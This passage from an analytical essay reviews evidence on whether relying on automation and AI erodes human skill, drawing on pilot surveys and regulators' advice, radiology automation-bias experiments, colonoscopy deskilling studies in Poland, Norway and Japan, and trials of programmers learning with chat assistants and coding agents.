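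The pilots may well have been telling the truth about how often they practised. As Gillen points out, a pilot who reports flying by hand may still be using a flight director and every other aid except the autopilot. Most of the 747 pilots practised this way. Similarly, a lawyer who says she still writes her own briefs might mean that she writes up an argument an AI has constructed. Asking workers how much they do unaided could therefore give a misleading picture of which skills they are keeping.

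Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make many. Haslbeck and Hoermann did find a difference, but Gillen could easily have missed one of that size because he had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, and a five-point grade is a crude measure of precision.

### Why pilots leave the automation on

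IATA asked pilots what percentage of their approaches they flew with limited automation. Of the 3,113 who answered about flying with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, 53% said none, and another 18% said 5% or 10% of approaches. Answers about the autopilot alone varied widely. 19% of pilots said they never flew an approach with it off, and 16% said they always did. Some of the pilots who answered "none" work for airlines that forbid the practice, so the figures reflect airline rules as well as pilots' choices.

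Most pilots think manual practice matters, so indifference does not explain the low numbers. When IATA asked whether it becomes less important with more automation or experience, 3,111 of 3,778 pilots said it never does. Some called flying by hand the most enjoyable part of the job. Aviation should be a favourable case for voluntary practice, because pilots value the skill, like using it and know that their lives may depend on it.

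Pilots most often gave bad weather and poor visibility as reasons for leaving the automation on, followed by heavy traffic and fatigue. Many of their reasons are sensible, and a tired crew in a storm should use the help available. But if every pilot follows this reasoning, they will practise manual flying mainly in easy conditions, even though the automation may fail in difficult ones.

Other reasons have more to do with employers. Airlines use *flight-data monitoring*, which records each flight and flags deviations from set limits. Pilots told IATA that managers at some airlines used these records to punish people. One wrote that a pilot who had an incident while flying by hand with automation available could expect punishment. Such a pilot has permission to practise but takes all the blame for a mistake made while practising. When IATA asked pilots to rank the causes of declining manual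 competence, the most common first choice was airline policies that favour automation (1,129 pilots), followed by lack of practice (762).

Lack of practice can also perpetuate itself. About 37% of pilots said they had at some time been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, and some said they trusted it more than their own skills. Pilots who feel out of practice have good reason not to practise with passengers aboard, so their skills decline further. First officers may also need the captain's approval to fly manually. One pilot told IATA they had hesitated because they feared the captain would criticise their flying.

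A smaller survey from 2025 suggests that these pressures affect newcomers most. Sunjoo Advani, who runs the consultancy International Development of Technology, worked on it with Kathy Abbott of the FAA and presented it at an industry conference. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines surveyed as both 22 and 23. The respondents were chief pilots and training managers, and 30% of them admitted knowing little about how well their own pilots flew by hand.

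Some survey respondents mentioned the fear of showing up in flight-data monitoring, and said that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. "So how are they ever going to gain the right experience?" one added. This is a problem for the second premise, that newcomers given the choice will still build the skill. Junior pilots have the most to learn from an hour of manual flying, but they are also more likely to make a visible mistake and have less standing to insist on the practice. However, the evidence is second-hand because managers answered the survey, and Halldale gives no figures for how much less the junior pilots practised.

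Experience did not guarantee good manual flying either. Advani described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level after switching to a control mode with less computer help. In a separate analysis of flight data from one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, which Advani considered poor technique.

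### Encouragement from regulators

Regulators have known about the problem for years and have mostly responded by encouraging practice. The FAA issued the alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) after an analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for instance when workload was low, but did not require any pilot to use them.

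Four years later, the FAA gave more detail in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which lists the NASA study of 747 pilots as related guidance. By then it had added several hand-flown manoeuvres to the training that airlines must provide, including recovery from a bounced landing and flight without reliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, it advised airlines to "permit and encourage" manual flying, at times for a whole departure or arrival, and to let the captain decide when it was appropriate. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence for the number.

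The FAA's caution about quotas is understandable, because nobody has established how many hours of manual flying a pilot needs. But there is also no good evidence that pilots will practice enough if left to decide for themselves, and Casner's and Gillen's studies suggest that many do not, at least in raw-data flying and navigation. By demanding evidence only for a quota, the FAA in effect treats voluntary practice as adequate until someone proves otherwise.

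The FAA's 2022 advice is broader but also has no legal force. It says that airlines and pilots share responsibility for maintaining manual skills, and warns that policies requiring too much automation may cause pilots to lose them. It notes that manual flying takes mental as well as physical skill, and that accident reports show a pattern of errors by crews who lacked the mental skills in unusual situations. It also notes that pilots know many of the standard test exercises so well that the results may not reveal their underlying ability. It suggests instead a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

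European regulators are more hesitant. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (June 2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's updated advice, calls for a careful assessment of when crews should practise manual flying on commercial flights. It encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in service, and leaves each airline to identify suitable opportunities. The agency decided that the problem did not warrant a binding directive.

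After twelve years of such advice, European airlines' policies still vary widely. According to the same EASA bulletin, some require full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA also wants airlines to use flight-data monitoring to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks. This is a reasonable way to find out whether practice makes flights less safe, but it relies on the records that many pilots fear. IATA had already urged airlines to monitor manual flying without punishing pilots, and RASG-PA went further, recommending that airlines tolerate larger deviations when pilots are practising.

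A working paper submitted in 2019 to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, proposed a panel to address pilots' dependence on automation and recommend ways to maintain their manual skills. According to Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study*, the panel's worldwide study found that cockpit technology had advanced faster than training and guidance, and that many pilots relied too heavily on automation and lacked fundamental hand-flying skills. In July 2025, the United States and an international federation of pilots' associations told ICAO that it should reconsider how it defines some of the competencies pilots need in light of the findings.

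Encouragement has therefore not solved the problem, although pilots might have lost even more skill without it. Nobody has compared similar airlines that did and did not encourage practice. Canada's regulator told Halldale that it had introduced a policy requiring pilots to show that they can fly competently by hand in their annual proficiency checks.

Airlines disagree about whether to require manual practice on ordinary flights. Most respondents to Advani's survey favoured such practice, and many wanted more of it, but they were divided over making some of it mandatory. "Mandatory does not always lead to a better solution," Advani told the conference, according to Halldale, arguing that some practice should stay voluntary. A monthly quota, for example, could push a tired pilot to fly by hand in poor weather because the month was nearly over. Compulsory simulator sessions avoid that danger,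 but Advani thinks they cannot replace real flights. He said that simulators are forgiving and that pilots build confidence by dealing with real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise.

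## Radiologists and other doctors who read images with AI

Radiologists who use AI usually still look at the scan, unlike pilots, who stop steering when they turn on the autopilot. The software marks suspicious spots or suggests a rating, and the radiologist decides whether to agree. It is therefore hard to predict how much practice radiologists lose by using AI.

Studies of doctors who read images with AI measure several effects that people often confuse. *Automation bias* harms a doctor's judgment while the AI is in use. It is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it does not flag. *Deskilling* means that a doctor reads images worse without AI than they did before they started using it. AI can also change which cases a doctor sees, because some screening programmes use it to sort scans before anyone looks at them.

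A right to decline AI would let doctors turn off a program they realise is misleading them, which would end the automation bias. It wouldn't restore a skill that has already faded or give doctors a say over scans that software has removed from their pile.

Using AI to sort scans could change a radiologist's work a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms (breast X-rays) with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* mentions another study, in which radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms at all. A radiologist in such a programme could decline AI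 for every scan they read and still lose much of the practice of recognising a healthy breast. MASAI tracked cancers and workload, so it doesn't show whether reading fewer scans harms a radiologist's skill.

### Misleading advice

American radiologists have used software to mark mammograms since 1998, when regulators approved the first such system. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which adopted the software. Radiologists at those seven correctly cleared 90.2% of healthy women before adopting it and 87.2% afterward, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers they found rose slightly, but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

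The software did no better after mammography went digital. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared more than 600,000 examinations that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. This may reflect automation bias, although the women examined with and without the software may also have differed. Neither study compared radiologists' unaided reading before and after years of use, so this long history provides little evidence about deskilling.

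Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. For each one, they showed the radiologists a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

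| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice best, but even they read fewer than half of the mammograms with bad advice correctly. Every mammogram came with advice, so the experiment compares good advice with bad and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

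A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

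Even modest training may help doctors resist misleading AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found that misleading AI nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. The accuracy of residents who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging stayed about the same. However, the early-stage residents were already weak at part of the task. Even when the AI was right, they rated only 44% of the malignant cases correctly on the standard scale, though they chose the right next step for the patient in 92%.

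Experience gives less protection when the AI misses something. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on a mammography study in which experienced radiologists judged the AI's false alarms well but tended to go along with it when it missed a cancer. A likely reason is that a false alarm gives the radiologist a particular spot to examine, while a missed cancer has to be found by searching the image without a prompt. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that people used to a good AI system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

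Radiologists show the same imbalance at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked how 389 radiologists at a large hospital system read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They accepted the AI's result 13 percentage points more often when it reported no clot than when it reported one. Some of this trust is reasonable because most patients who have such a scan have no clot, but errors are also hardest to notice when the AI reports no clot.

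These findings lend some support to the fifth premise of the case for an opt-in rule, that the skill people keep is what lets them catch AI errors. People who know the work better catch more of them. But experienced and inexperienced radiologists differ in more than practice, and none of these experiments varied how much unaided work people did. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to be a good substitute for knowing the work. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

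### Radiologists tested without AI

There is little evidence on deskilling in radiology, which is striking given how much AI the profession uses. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study that directly tested whether doctors keep a skill after using AI, and those doctors performed colonoscopies. The review was selective, however, and other colonoscopy studies exist.

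*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* comes closest to the right design. It examines how three senior radiologists' detection of small growths in the lung changed after routine AI assistance stopped, using 980 chest scans they had first read before their hospital introduced AI. Whatever the results were, three radiologists are too few to establish what happens to radiologists in general.

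The much larger study of lung clots doesn't show how well radiologists read scans without AI, because they could see the AI's results. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and disagreement fell sharply after that. They may have been learning when the AI was right or just deferring to it. The number of scans per radiologist also doubled over the period, leaving less time to question the AI's results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the radiologists again without the AI.

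### Colonoscopy in Poland

The Polish study described earlier, which found a fall in detection, comes closest to a direct test. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the AI marked possible ones on the screen. Doctors judge one another by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

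*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the unaided procedures beforehand (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

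The doctors did not choose when to use AI, because all four clinics were in a trial that assigned it by date. The system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The trial concerned cancer screening, but the study used procedures from patients who came for diagnosis, and the date also determined whether AI was used for them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical summary for gastroenterologists, notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned every patient in the later unaided group.

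Under an opt-in rule, doctors would decide when to use the AI, instead of having it assigned by date. They might turn it on for difficult patients or at the end of a tiring day, and do only the easy procedures without it. Their detection rates with and without AI would then reflect those choices as well as their skill. Assignment by date largely avoids this problem, but it also means the study can't show how much unaided work doctors would choose to do.

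The doctors still had plenty of unaided practice. In the later period, which excludes the first 100 procedures at each clinic, they did 734 colonoscopies with AI and 648 without it, a usage share of about 0.53. They did nearly as many unaided procedures in those three months as in the three months before AI. If the fall was real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it, because the minimum share *m* of unaided work would then have to exceed 0.47 even for doctors with decades of experience. The research on skill decay gives no reason to expect a figure that high.

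Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the colonoscopy image when they used AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If this is right, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not searching as hard.

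In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder interpretation called *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

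### Objections to the Polish study

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics nearly doubled when AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase as a possible source of error. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

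*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a Montreal study of 1,700 procedures, gives some reason to doubt that tiredness explains the fall. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three procedures of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. But the effects of a long day at one hospital may differ from those of three months of heavier schedules at another.

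The patients changed too, with more men in the later unaided group (45% instead of 38%) and a lower median age (59 instead of 62). Men have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate, but younger people have fewer. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the clinics introduced AI. Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. For more than a third of the procedures, the researchers didn't know why the patient had come.

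Osmani also doubted that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. The researchers had chosen a short period so that the doctors' skill would have little time to change for other reasons. Both points are fair, and together they favour the explanation based on attention, because within weeks people can pick up a habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, and perhaps drop it as quickly.

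The study's other measures are more ambiguous. The average number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per procedure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the lack of a significant fall in either number is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for adenomas in general, because their number fell by about a fifth, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. If doctors were missing more growths, the additional ones they missed were probably mostly less urgent.

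The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's change could be due to chance. Rates fell most at clinics where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues note that this may partly be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight points on average, so doctors with undiminished skill should have found adenomas in more than a third of patients. A loss of skill could explain low detection both with and without AI, but so could busier clinics or healthier patients. Budzyń and colleagues take the result as a warning about the earlier trials, in which exposure to AI may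 also have made doctors perform worse without it.

In their reply to the letters, the researchers described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, since the study offers modest evidence that unaided performance fell after AI was introduced but only weak evidence that the doctors lost a skill.

### Results from Norway and Japan

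Two other studies tested doctors without AI and found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Doctors there worked in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023.

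| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Procedures in the main analysis | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013 | 4,712, half unaided |
| What determined AI use | The date | The phase of the study | The room |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days between AI days | Before and after the AI phase | In rooms without AI |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced doctors: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% | Did not decline over three years |

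(The Norwegian figures count procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.)

In Norway, neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same. The results for experienced doctors are still consistent with a true fall of about five points. The Norwegian measure would also miss any loss in detecting the smallest growths, and the Polish results suggest that a loss is most likely among small ones. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps even while they had it, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case using it would have put little of their skill at risk.

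Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. They tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have carried habits from those days into their unaided work. The Japanese results count against this explanation, because doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline.

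The Japanese study also has weaknesses. It comes from a single centre, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise approving editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

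Researchers disagree about whether the same data show that doctors miss cancers while the AI is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found 31 cases of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI, compared with 16 in a group of equal size that had AI. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them. They thought it more likely that the patients had differed in some way the study hadn't measured. If Henry and East are right, the problem is momentary distraction, and a doctor could solve it by turning the AI off.

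None of these studies shows what would happen under an opt-in rule, because the researchers or the clinics guaranteed that doctors would do much of their work unaided, about half of all procedures in Poland and Japan. Doctors with more freedom may do much less unaided work. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a report by the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a survey of 124 doctors in American veterans' hospitals. About three quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter of the 124 worried about relying on it too much. The Japanese results are encouraging about doctors who work unaided half the time, but they can't be applied to doctors who do so one time in ten.

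### Doctors who learn with AI

There is less evidence about newcomers, but it is mildly hopeful. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%). When the AI was removed, their detection rate returned to about its original level, after adjustment for differences between patients. They seem to have benefited from the AI without learning much from it. But they were also gaining experience throughout, so the study can't rule out that AI slowed their learning. All of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and some did fewer than 30 in the final phase.

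*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of doctors who had trained with AI from the start and doctors who had trained conventionally. It reported better results for the AI-trained group. This is the opposite of never-skilling, plausibly because beginners learn what a subtle growth looks like when they see the AI mark one. However, the study covered only six doctors, so a single talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

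*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI raised adenoma detection while less experienced doctors were using it, but the paper lists their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research. The trainees in these studies also did not choose how much to use the AI, so the second premise, that newcomers given the choice will still build the skill, remains mostly untested in medicine.

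### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

Finding a growth in an image is a narrow task, and AI may affect broader judgment differently. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had adopted AI for planning radiation treatment. The software proposes how to direct radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and the staff review and adjust the plan. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

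With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better by the hospital's measures. But after a few months, some staff began to describe changes in their own habits and skills. One dosimetrist, a specialist who draws up treatment plans, used to make three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior oncologist said he was less often able to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan. "My intuition is rusting," he told the researchers. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

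The researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop. They managed it but took longer than they used to. This is the closest the study comes to a test, and the paper gives no times from before or after. The paper also presents a remark about having "unlearned some optimizations" as a dosimetrist's, but labels the quote as a physicist's.

A study of this kind can show how people experience a change, when they notice it and what they do about it, but not how much skill they lost or how common the loss is. The participants were volunteers, and a year of conversations about fading skills may have made them more inclined to think their own were fading. Partway through, the researchers also changed the software to show how colleagues had handled earlier cases and why, so the study didn't test the original AI alone. Slower manual planning could also reflect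 a loss of speed but not of judgment.

Macnamara and colleagues claim that experts may lose skill without knowing it. In the interviews, some of these specialists did notice a loss, or thought they did, while the hospital's figures showed nothing wrong. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" Anyone who had lost skill without noticing could not have reported it to the researchers.

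A minority of the staff took steps to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly contest in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. The contest gave them practice even though they then used the AI's plan. Ehsan and colleagues say the general trend was complacency, although many of the staff cared about their craft and feared losing it.

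Staff who did practise manually had to fit it around the hospital's priorities. One oncologist outlined tumours and organs by hand in a weekly session to maintain his skills, but recorded the time as quality assurance for the AI. When a physicist argued in a workshop that staff needed time for manual practice, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell while the AI was making them 15% faster.

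## Programmers and the skills that newcomers may never form

The cancer specialists who felt their intuition weakening had built it before they used AI. The second premise of the case for an opt-in rule is that newcomers who can choose whether to use AI will still build the skill. Programming offers some of the best evidence on this, because researchers can randomly assign some people an AI assistant, take it away within the hour and test what they learned.

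### Learning from errors

Programmers learn much of their trade from their mistakes. When a program stops with an error message, the programmer guesses the cause, changes a line and runs the program again to test the guess. Along the way they learn things they weren't looking for. According to *Agents That Teach* (2026), a developer with a problem used to search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternatives and then write a fix they could understand and justify.

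A chat assistant shortens this process because the programmer can paste in the error message and get back corrected code. A *coding agent*, which edits files and runs code by itself, can remove the process by fixing an error before the programmer knows about it. A programmer with an agent can deliver working software without reading any of its code.

Programmers run into trouble when the AI gets stuck and they have to take over. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises interviews by Starr and Storey, who found that AI tools made developers' work easier at first, then harder once they had to debug code they hadn't written.

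### A trial with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects this kind of learning. They ran the study at Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models and had no commercial reason to want a result unfavorable to AI. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

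The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half had only the instructions and a web search. The other half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution, and the researchers prompted them to use it. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. The researchers paid a flat fee of $150 and told people to work as fast as they could.

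The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01), so chance is unlikely to explain it. Its exact size is slightly unclear because the paper reports 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.

The AI group gained little in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 completed both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

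The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others forced people to think about how Trio works, such as a warning that they had forgotten to make the program wait for an operation. Shen and Tamkin believe people became better at debugging by solving these problems alone. This is plausible, but they hadn't planned to compare question types, and they didn't control how many errors each person ran into.

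Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, though Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. Those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. In software, then, the second premise applies to more than people in their first job, because even experienced programmers often have to learn a library or language that is new to them.

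### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
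| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the average score was about 69% for the 12 people in the top three rows, roughly the same as for people without AI, and about 33% for the 12 in the bottom three. People who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and learned the least. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

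All 24 people used AI, so an opt-in rule would treat them alike. It gives workers no reason to ask for an explanation when they could just take the code. People can also abandon a good habit quickly. Four of them began by asking questions but ended up handing all the work to the AI within 35 minutes, under instructions to hurry. They scored poorly, largely because they had learned none of the concepts in the second task.

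The table doesn't show that asking questions caused people to learn more, because participants chose how they used the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may already have known more about this kind of programming. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score comes from a group of two. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the study doesn't establish cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that such trials don't establish lasting loss of skill.

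Other studies of how people use AI have the same weakness. In *AI literacy over tool design*, Azimi (2026) randomly assigned 33 master's students to use either an AI study coach or any AI tools they chose during a seven-week data course. The two groups' marks did not differ. Students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better in both groups, but anyone organised enough to make such rules might have done well anyway. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more AI help when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, but weaker solvers may have asked more often.

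To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign people a style of AI use and then test them without AI. They can at least influence that style. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a randomised trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction improved the way students prompted AI for learning. An employer could offer similar instruction and still keep AI use optional.

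### Coding agents and unfamiliar code

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied 54 computer science students who each built a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

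The agent users built more accurate pages in less time but understood their own code much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. All the students then had to add features with only the restricted chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with better code, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that.

With the agent, students who had done badly on an earlier web programming test produced pages as accurate as those of students who had done well, but understood them less. A manager who judged newcomers by their finished work could therefore miss that some of them weren't learning. The students recognised that they understood less with the agent, but still preferred it to the chatbot. This is some evidence against the second premise, though many also liked the idea of switching between the two.

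Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes without looking. But the careful reviewers had also done better on the earlier test, and even they scored below the average chatbot user. For these students, reviewing code was a less effective way to understand it than writing it.

The experiment measured how well students understood one small program, not their general programming skill. A second experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), tested more directly how well people catch errors. In it, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen,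 and asked them to find the errors without help.

| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Because every participant worked in all three ways, differences between people are unlikely to explain the results. People who used the assistant knew their program less well than if they had written it alone, but much better than a stranger would. They saved about ten minutes of programming and lost only half a minute when searching for errors. For a program this short, many employers would accept that trade, even though people missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. The drawbacks may be greater for large systems that programmers have to maintain for years.

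Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in code they had written themselves because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in code they had written with AI. Five said they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made earlier. In the programs written with AI, people found errors more slowly if they had used more of the assistant's code or copied more of the task description into their prompts.

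### Tests after days, weeks and months

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz a few minutes after the tasks, so it can't show how long the gap lasts. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 beginners twice. Students using ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming problems, compared with 69% for those using an ordinary web search. On a recall test immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group forgot no faster than the web search group, but they had learned less to begin with and didn't catch up.

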